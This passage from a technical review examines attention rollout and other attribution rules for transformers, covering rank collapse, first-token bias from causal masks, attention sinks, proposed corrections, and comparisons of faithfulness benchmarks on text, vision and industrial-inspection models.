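| RoBERTa-base | 99.7% | 90% |
| DistilBERT | 100% | 97% |
| FT-Transformer, three versions | 11–44% | 10–32% |

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers trained on unlabelled images, while DeiT-B and ViT-B/16 were trained on labelled photographs. FT-Transformer works on tabular data, here house prices and particle physics. Random matrices met the condition only 24 to 30% of the time, so the near-perfect figures reflect something the models learned. Rola doesn't know what that is or why the two supervised vision models fail in their later layers.

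When the bound failed, it typically overstated attention's part of the coefficient by only 1.6% in DeiT-B and 3.7% in ViT-B/16. The error was larger in the house-price models, at 23 to 38%, partly because they have only eight content tokens, so each attention weight is large.

Even an exact bound for every layer doesn't give a good estimate for the whole stack. For the three DINOv2 models in the table, the average bound on the complete rollout was 0.44, 0.36 and 0.065, while the coefficients of the averaged rollouts were 0.093, 0.075 and 0.0022. Most of the looseness comes from two effects unrelated to Rola's condition. The coefficient of a product is usually well below the product of the coefficients, because the pair of tokens that differs most in one layer need not be the pair that differs most in the next. Averaging over images lowers the coefficient further.

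### A collapsed rollout in a model that works

The last of those figures is a serious problem for rollout. A coefficient of 0.0022 in the 24-layer DINOv2-L means that the averaged rollout rows of any two patches differ in at most 0.22% of the credit. If rollout described the model correctly, the patches would end up with almost identical vectors. But people use DINOv2's patch vectors to label the objects in an image and estimate the distance to each part of a scene, which they couldn't do if the patches were interchangeable.

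The bound of 0.065 is an average of limits for single images, so the coefficient for a single image is at most 0.065 on average. That is larger than 0.0022 but still very small, so averaging over images doesn't fully explain the low value.

Rollout must leave out or get wrong whatever keeps the patches distinct. Rola lists the value projections, the feed-forward network, normalisation and the weight of the skip connection, which LayerScale changes in DINOv2. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, but changing attention's share $\alpha$ alone could matter a lot. With $\alpha = 0.09$, even attention matrices with identical rows would leave the identity matrix with a coefficient of $0.91^{24}$, or 0.10.

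Attention can make all token vectors alike, a problem called rank collapse. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that this happens in a stack of attention layers without skip connections or feed-forward networks, provided that the weights are small enough. The collapse is much faster than multiplying fixed matrices would suggest. At a fixed rate of mixing, it might take a dozen layers to shrink the differences between tokens a thousandfold, but at the rate they proved, it takes two or three. Attention matrices depend on the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, their attention rows do too, and the next layer mixes them even more thoroughly.

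Skip connections prevent token vectors from becoming identical because one path always carries the original vectors through every layer. Dong and colleagues show that, with skip connections, there are infinitely many weight settings for which the differences between token vectors never shrink, however deep the model. Feed-forward networks can also slow the convergence, but layer normalisation doesn't help. In their experiments on standard architectures, pure attention converged quickly to identical token vectors, and skip connections did the most to stop it.

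Rollout collapses even when it includes the skip connection because it replaces the sum of the old vector and the attention output with an average. Suppose that attention adds the same vector to every token. The difference between two tokens, $x_i - x_j$, does not change, because the skip connection adds both old vectors back at full size. Rollout's average halves that difference. Over 24 layers, rollout would shrink it to less than a ten-millionth of its original size, while the real difference stayed the same. In a trained model, the value and output matrices can also push two tokens apart, which no average with positive weights can represent.

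### Causal masks and the first token

In a model that generates text, the rows become equal and converge on the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias, which arises because the causal mask hides later tokens.

Three tokens are enough to see it. Let each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.33 & 0.33 & 0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

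No token has a preference for any other. These are nevertheless the scores for the last position:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no skip connection | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, α = 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Twelve layers, α = 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The first token gains attribution because it reaches the last position both directly and through the tokens in between. The skip connection favours the last token for a few layers, but if the connection's share is fixed, the first token eventually receives more attribution.

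Chowdhury derives a formula for the same even attention over a long text without skip connections. If $x$ is a token's position as a fraction of the text, its influence on the last position after $H$ layers is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac1x\Big)^{H-1}$$

With one layer, the first tenth of the text has 10% of the influence. Integrating the formula gives 33% with two layers, 60% with three and 97% with six.

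*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a product of learned causal attention matrices converges on the first token as the number of layers grows, as long as the model's weights stay within certain limits. The proof relies on the softmax giving every visible token a weight above zero, so some attention always shifts towards the start. Limiting each token to a window of recent positions slows the convergence but doesn't stop it. If all tokens can see a prefix of several tokens, the weight ends up spread over that prefix.

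Their theorem leaves out the skip connection. Herasimchyk and colleagues add it and find that the outcome depends on the sum of the attention shares over all layers. If the sum grows without limit as layers are added, all the weight goes to the first token. This collapse happens with any fixed share above zero, including one half. If the shares shrink quickly enough for the sum to stay finite, every token keeps some of its own content.

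Real models have a finite number of layers, so these theorems don't determine what happens in any particular model. The theorems' rates also depend on the smallest attention weight, which may be tiny. In DINOv2, which has no mask, Rola found that limits on $\kappa$ based on the smallest weight were 24 to 41% too high per layer on average, even in matrices averaged over images, and that excess compounds with depth.

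Herasimchyk and colleagues describe three factors that affect the result in finite models. The mask moves weight towards the start, while stronger skip connections and position encodings that favour nearby tokens move it towards the end. Together these often give a U shape, with the least influence in the middle. The researchers connect this to the finding that language models use information in the middle of a long text less well, but they didn't test whether the U shape causes the drop in performance.

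Some preference for early tokens is therefore real, but rollout exaggerates it. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) tested this in four Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models that answered questions about a short text. They replaced tokens one at a time with similar ones and measured the effect on the answer. The effects were almost unrelated to position, but rollout's scores had rank correlations of −0.54 to −0.91 with closeness to the answer, meaning that earlier tokens tended to score higher. Attention flow was even worse, ranking the tested tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts for the Qwen3 models.

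The effect builds up with depth, as in the three-token example. When Jin and colleagues used only the first two layers of their smaller Qwen3 models, rollout favoured recent tokens, with a correlation of 0.59. With all 28 layers it was −0.66. They explain this by counting paths. A token $m$ positions before the answer has

$$\binom{m+L-1}{L-1}$$

paths to it through $L$ layers. With 28 layers, that is 28 paths for the token just before the answer and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ for one 100 positions back. If all connections were equally strong, rollout would add up these paths and the early token would win by an enormous margin. Real attention rows sum to one, which weakens the effect, but the ranking evidently survives.

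### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention from many other tokens, often regardless of what it means. In a text generator it is usually the first token, which makes the bias worse. Suppose every later token gives half of its attention to the first. If attention and the residual connection are weighted equally, a random walk moves to the first token with probability 0.25 at each layer and can never leave. After 28 layers, the first token has 99.97% of the score. If each later token gave it only 5% of its attention, it would have 51%.

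That credit may be mostly undeserved. Kobayashi and colleagues found that, in BERT, tokens that receive large attention weights often contribute short vectors. Rollout doesn't use the vectors, so it can't distinguish a sink from an important word.

The formula above doesn't prove Chowdhury's claim that sinks come from the mask rather than from training. It describes influence accumulated over several layers, and in its setting each attention map is perfectly even. A sink is a column of large weights inside one map, so a perfectly even map has none. The mask may encourage models to learn sinks, but the formula doesn't show that it forces them to.

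In models without a mask, sinks can lower or raise $\kappa$. If every token gives at least half of its attention to SEP, any two rows overlap by at least half, so $\kappa$ is at most 0.5. But special tokens can have unusual attention rows, which can raise $\kappa$. The DINOv2 models in Rola's table have four registers, extra tokens where the model can store information about the whole image. In about half of the layers, one of the two most different rows in the averaged attention belonged to a register or to CLS, and leaving that token out lowered $\kappa$ by up to 0.16. Special tokens also caused most failures of Rola's condition in the language models. Removing two of them per text eliminated 713 of the 732 failures in RoBERTa and DistilBERT.

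The coefficient itself is less informative in a text generator. The first token's row is always $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so if any later token gives the first token only 5% of its attention, $\kappa$ is at least 0.95, even if the other rows are nearly the same. Rola left such models out for this reason.

### Proposed corrections

Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see, but they give no formula. Metzger and colleagues scale by position, which suits attention flow because flow grows in proportion to distance when all connections are equally strong. This scaling would not be enough for rollout, whose scores grow roughly as the distance to the power $L-1$.

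One could instead divide rollout's scores by those that even attention would produce. In the two-layer example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the divisors would be 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so a score of 0.32 would count for more at the middle token than at the first. This works badly in deep models because the divisors for late tokens approach zero. After 12 layers the last token's divisor is 0.008, and dividing by it would multiply any error in the token's score by about 130. Jin and colleagues tested only the standard versions of rollout and flow, so their results don't show how much a normalised version would help.

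Deleting the sink and rescaling the remaining rows is simpler, and Rola did this to study content tokens. But as Rola points out, the result is a different random walk from the original. It leaves out anything that passed through the deleted token.

Another approach is to correct the attention share. *Pay Attention to What Matters* (2024) traces the influence of an instruction through a language model and argues that equal weighting greatly overestimates the influence of past tokens. It weights the two routes by the lengths of their vectors instead. Herasimchyk and colleagues measure the shares with the Shapley formula, and the measured shares keep their advantage when blank-out scores replace gradients as the reference. On 256-token texts, the average error against blank-out scores was 0.64 without the skip connection, 0.63 with equal weighting and 0.10 with measured shares. The blank-out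 and gradient profiles differed by 0.06, so there isn't much error left to remove. Using measured shares is the best-supported correction for average influence by position, but it hasn't yet been shown to rank the words of a particular text correctly.

The problem takes a different form in models that take images as input and generate text. *AtMan* (2023) applied rollout to one such model and found large false peaks at the last two image patches, which it tentatively attributes to the causal mask. Because these peaks are at the end of the image, a correction that only lowers the scores of early tokens would not remove them. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adds a normalisation designed for visual tokens and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the image.

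Jin and colleagues' method, RIFT, scores a token by its single best path to the answer instead of adding up all paths, so many weak paths can't outweigh one strong one. Each connection's length is one divided by its weight in $\tfrac12(I + A)$, and the best path has the shortest total length. A step along the skip connection has a length between 1 and 2, while a step through an attention weight of 0.1 has a length of 20 and one through a weight of 0.01 has a length of 200. RIFT's scores had average rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing tokens, compared with 0.03 to 0.37 for rollout.

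For the token that contained the answer, the best path used attention only once in 94 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task. This makes the choice of $\alpha$ less important, because such paths all have the same number of skip steps and differ mainly in one attention weight. It also suggests that the method did well because the tasks mostly asked the model to find a word or letter in the text and copy it, which one strong attention step can do. The texts had at most 307 tokens and the models at most 4 billion parameters. A question that requires combining many parts of a long document might not have a single best path.

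## How the rules compare in tests of faithfulness

Most results so far come from researchers who introduced one of the rules and chose the models, data and measures themselves. Wider comparisons are especially important for rollout. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast MRI classifiers, describes rollout as empirically motivated but not theoretically justified.

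### Text models

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* combines several kinds of layer table with rollout and compares the results with blank-out scores. The model was BERT, before and after fine-tuning on the masked-word task described earlier, with 2,138 test sentences. The rank correlations were:

| Table used in each layer | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
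| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Vector lengths, skip vector included | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing scored highest, but even its correlations are low. This may be partly due to the measure, because when only one word affects the answer, the order of the others is mostly noise. In a ten-token sentence, a method that always ranked the deciding word first and put the other nine in random order would have an average correlation of 0.27.

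GlobEnc did no better than random scores, although it had agreed closely with gradient saliency in its own ablation and had beaten rollout in ALTI's removal tests, one of which also used masked verbs. The removal tests depend mainly on which tokens a method ranks highest, whereas a rank correlation gives the order of the unimportant tokens equal weight.

You and colleagues also compared removal curves for BERT, where a larger gap between the curves is better. On short film-review sentences, AttnLRP came out slightly ahead of CP-LRP, which holds attention constant. Their correlation test had put CP-LRP far ahead:

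| Scores used to rank the tokens | SST (short) | IMDB (long) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token removal effects | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| CP-LRP | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | 6.36 |

The correlation test uses the effects of removing single tokens as the correct answer. Yet on long reviews, ranking tokens by these effects gives a gap less than half as large as the gap from either LRP method. Long reviews often repeat the same clue, which removing one token at a time misses. A method can therefore agree poorly with these effects and still find the words that matter together.

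The difference between the two LRP methods may not matter much in larger models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compared them on 60 cases where language models had failed at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and found that the methods performed about equally well.

Rollout also did worse than integrated gradients in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens according to their scores under each method. The gap between the two masking results was 2.5 for rollout and 14.6 for integrated gradients on factual prompts, 28.9 and 61.6 on reading comprehension questions, and 7.1 and 11.1 on film reviews. Both methods seem to identify some of the tokens that matter, but rollout does so less well, which fits its bias towards early tokens in models with a causal mask.

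*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports an even larger gap for transformers that analyse gene activity in individual cells. On a removal test, relevance propagation with AttnLRP's rules scored 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14, while rollout scored 0.02, −0.002 and 0.89. The researchers used the same test to choose the best combination of LRP rules for each model. This gave LRP an advantage over rollout, which has nothing to tune, but is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

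### Vision transformers

The broadest comparison comes from Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*. They removed the highest-ranked parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much each model's accuracy suffered, on a scale where higher is better. The table shows four of their models and an average over the six that all of these methods could explain:

| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | FlexiViT-L | DeiT3-H | Average of six |
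|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5 | 21.2 | 19.2 | 29.0 | 24.2 |
| Rollout | 31.4 | 41.1 | 23.2 | 31.2 | 31.3 |
| Last-layer attention | 39.1 | 50.8 | 41.7 | 52.0 | 42.6 |
| CP-LRP | 33.2 | 48.0 | 24.9 | 56.3 | 37.2 |
| DecompX | 38.9 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 47.2 | 40.4 |
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 21.8 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| GAE | 51.8 | 40.7 | 53.0 | 64.6 | 48.7 |

GAE has the best average score but the worst score on EVA2-S apart from random. AttnLRP is far ahead on EVA2-S but does slightly worse than rollout on FlexiViT-L. A test on only one of these models could therefore rank either GAE or AttnLRP first. AttnLRP's published average of 44.9 puts it ahead of last-layer attention, but that average includes a seventh model, SigLIP, which the attention-based methods couldn't explain because it has no classification token. On the six models where both were tested, AttnLRP and last-layer attention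 are about equal.

Rollout scored below last-layer attention on all six, and also on a smaller vision transformer with four sets of images. Chefer and colleagues found the reverse in their removal test on a standard vision transformer. The studies differ in models, images and removal methods, so it's hard to say what caused the reversal.

Mehri and colleagues also checked whether scores add up to the model's output. In the implementations they tested, the average gap between the total and the output was 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216 for CP-LRP, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that relevance propagation conserves the class score at every layer. Most of CP-LRP's average came from EVA2-S, where the gap was 1,233. CP-LRP still outscored GAE on that model's removal test, so scores can rank patches fairly usefully even when their total is far from the output.

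Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tried to run 13 attribution methods on eight image models. Rollout and AttnLRP worked on only one, the standard ViT-B/16. The other transformers limit attention to local windows, shrink the grid of patches from stage to stage, or replace softmax attention, and none has a classification token that attends to every patch. *HiLRP* (2026) warns that in such models, existing relevance rules either halt at an unsupported layer or silently stop conserving relevance.

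On ViT-B/16, the highest point of rollout's map fell inside the box around the object in 64% of images, compared with 83% for AttnLRP and 61% for a random point. The random score is high because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Rollout was the most stable method when the researchers slightly altered the images, with a sensitivity of 0.09 against 0.93 for AttnLRP. Stability alone is weak evidence in its favor, since a map that didn't depend on the image would be perfectly stable.

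The benchmark also takes the absolute value of every score before testing the maps. This turns evidence against the class into evidence for it, which can hurt AttnLRP's results but does not affect rollout, whose scores are never negative.

### Adding layers instead of multiplying them

*SkipPLUS* examines how to combine the layers. The researchers applied an attribution method several times, each time treating the vectors that enter a later layer as the input, and added up the maps. They tested a version called PLUS, which starts from the first layer, and SkipPLUS, which uses only the second half of the model. The tests used three vision transformers, two trained on ImageNet and one on bone X-rays.

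Adding the maps improved results for attention weights, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX. DecompX with SkipPLUS was the best method overall, except when the researchers added patches to an empty image for the EVA Large model, where it was competitive. DecompX doesn't multiply layer tables, so its improvement can't come from replacing rollout. Its maps were noisy when it started from the first layers and clearer when it started from later ones.

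ALTI combined with rollout gave almost all patches a score of zero on ViT Base and did worse than random, but it was competitive on EVA Large. GlobEnc had the opposite pattern, with scores vanishing on EVA Large but not on ViT Base. The researchers say the scores vanish because small numbers are multiplied repeatedly. But if each row of the layer matrices sums to one, each row of their product does too, so this can't be the whole explanation. The rest of the attribution would have to go to the classification token, which could happen if ALTI clipped the patches' contributions to that token to zero in layer after layer.

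Mehri and colleagues tested a similar change. They multiplied each input by its gradient, holding the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and the activation gates constant. On ViT-L this scored 40.5 in the removal test, and summing the same calculation over all the layers, along with the bias terms, raised the score to 62.4. On EVA2-S the score rose from 64.1 to 71.7, or to 71.5 without the bias terms. Like Im and colleagues' shortened rollout, summing over layers relies on the assumption that a position deep in the model still represents its original patch. The results suggest that this assumption often lowers the scores less than the noise from tracing everything back to the input.

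### An audit of explanations for industrial inspection

Rollout did much better in Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to recognise nine patterns of faults on silicon wafers. Their main measure was the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as they set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, so lower is better:

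| Method on the same transformer | Area |
|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.211 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 |
| Random order | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 |

Jia and colleagues explain this with their native-readout hypothesis, that an explanation is more faithful when it is based on the parts of the model that route information to the output. But RISE, which uses only the model's responses to 4,000 randomly masked copies of the image, did better than rollout on the same training run, scoring 0.093 compared with 0.221. Reading the attention maps took only one run of the model and gave a decent answer.

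The results changed when the researchers looked for the limits of their hypothesis using photographs of manufactured objects. The transformer, this time with pretrained weights, had to separate good objects from defective ones. Rollout's area rose to 0.770, which was worse than RISE's 0.656 but better than last-layer attention's 0.857. Rollout's maps overlapped with the real defects more than RISE's did (0.244 against 0.116), and more than the Grad-CAM maps of three other models. Rollout therefore showed a human inspector roughly where the defect was, but it ranked pixels poorly by how much the transformer's prediction depended on them.

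### Why the rankings disagree

Some reference scores used to test faithfulness favour certain methods. CP-LRP and GAE both use gradients, so either can agree with gradient saliency partly because of the shared calculation. If saliency is wrong about a model, a method that agrees with it is wrong too. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* recommends tasks where the researcher already knows which word should matter. This works when the model can hardly solve the task without using that word, but few tasks outside grammar are like this.

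Removal tests avoid this problem, but their results depend on what replaces the removed part. When Jia and colleagues blurred the wafer pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's area rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and it fell behind Grad-CAM on two convolutional networks, both of which it had easily beaten before. They suggest that blurring a compact fault leaves enough of it for the model to recognise. Zero means "background" in a wafer map, so it is a sensible replacement there, but a hole in the middle of a wafer is still unlike the training data.

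*SkipPLUS* left hidden patches out of the input and kept the correct positions for the others, so the model never saw a patch of artificial colour. Even then, tests that added patches and tests that removed them often favoured different methods. Vision transformers cope well with random gaps, so ranking patches in random order did well when patches were added and badly when they were removed.

Black-box methods depend on such choices too. RISE's area for the transformer on the object photographs was 0.656 with its original masks and 0.989 with masks twice as fine, although the second figure comes from only 50 images. RISE is therefore not a fixed standard for judging the other rules.

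The choice of which class to explain can also decide the outcome of a test. Rollout produces the same map for every class, so it does worst when a test concerns a class other than the one the model chose, or one of two objects in a photograph. *SkipPLUS* explains the correct class even when the model predicted another, to test whether methods can tell classes apart. Jia and colleagues explain the predicted class, which is fairer to rollout. Both choices are valid, but a method that does badly on the first kind of test may still trace tokens well and only lack a separate map for each class.

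Special tokens cause problems mostly in text. In one of the grammar sentences, "The pictures of some hat [masked verb] scaring Marcus", replacing "pictures" lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99. Value Zeroing gave "pictures" the highest score, gradient methods tended to give the highest score to "hat", and attention-based methods gave most of the credit to CLS. Excluding special tokens before ranking, as *Layer-wise Target Propagation* does on its factual prompts, can therefore help some rules much more than others.

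Finally, a method's results on one model only weakly predict its results on another. Across the eight models that Nishankar and colleagues tested, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order on every model. This figure excludes rollout and AttnLRP, which were run on only one model, but the results from *LibraGrad* suggest that these two methods are no more consistent.

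### Comparisons that isolate the skip weight

None of these benchmarks varies the attention share $\alpha$ while keeping everything else fixed. Rollout and last-layer attention differ in how many layers they use as well as in whether they include the skip connection. GAE differs from rollout in its attention share, but also in using gradients and clipping negative values, so GAE's wins in most of the models above don't show that equal weighting held rollout back. The rollout results from You et al. may not involve equal weighting, since their formula has no identity matrix.

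The two vector-length rows in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* come closest to testing the skip connection. Including the skip vector lowered the correlation with blank-out, although it had helped in GlobEnc's ablation. The paper doesn't specify whether its rollout step adds the identity matrix. If it does, the row with the skip vector counts the connection twice, and the drop would be evidence against double counting rather than against measuring the skip vector.

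Two earlier experiments give cleaner comparisons. GlobEnc's ablation compared a fixed residual share of one half with a measured skip vector, and Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollouts that differed only in the residual share. Measured shares did better in both, but neither experiment removed tokens from a particular text to test how they were ranked.

The effect of correcting gradients is easier to isolate, because Mehri and colleagues corrected those inside GAE without changing its identity matrix or its multiplication. The correction raised GAE's average from 48.7 to 51.5, a small gain compared with the 22-point increase on ViT-L from adding up gradients over the layers.

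### The rules side by side

The costs in the table are in addition to one ordinary run of the model.

| Rule | Skip connection | Layers | Leaves out | Extra cost | Class-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Fixed share of one half | Multiplied | Value vectors, normalisation, feed-forward network, classifier | One matrix product per layer | No |
| Attention flow | Fixed capacity of one half | Maximum flow | Same as rollout | One maximum flow per input token | No |
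| GlobEnc | Measured by vector length | Multiplied | Direction of vectors, feed-forward output, classifier | One vector per token pair in each layer | No |
| ALTI | Measured by closeness to the output | Multiplied | Opposing contributions, feed-forward network, classifier | One vector per token pair in each layer | No |
| Value Zeroing | Left in place but not scored | Multiplied | What each token keeps, classifier | Part of each layer again for every token | No |
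| GAE | Fixed weight of 1 | Multiplied | Negative contributions, content of the skip vector | One backward pass | Yes |
| CP-LRP | Split in proportion to its terms | Scores passed backward | Changes in attention weights and in normalisation's divisor | One backward pass | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Split in proportion to its terms | Scores passed backward | Changes in normalisation's divisor | One backward pass | Yes |
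| DecompX | Vectors added before scoring | Vectors carried forward | Changes in attention weights | One vector per token pair, through the whole model | Yes |
| SkipPLUS | As in the method it uses | Maps from later layers added | Mixing in the early layers | One attribution per starting layer | As in the method it uses |
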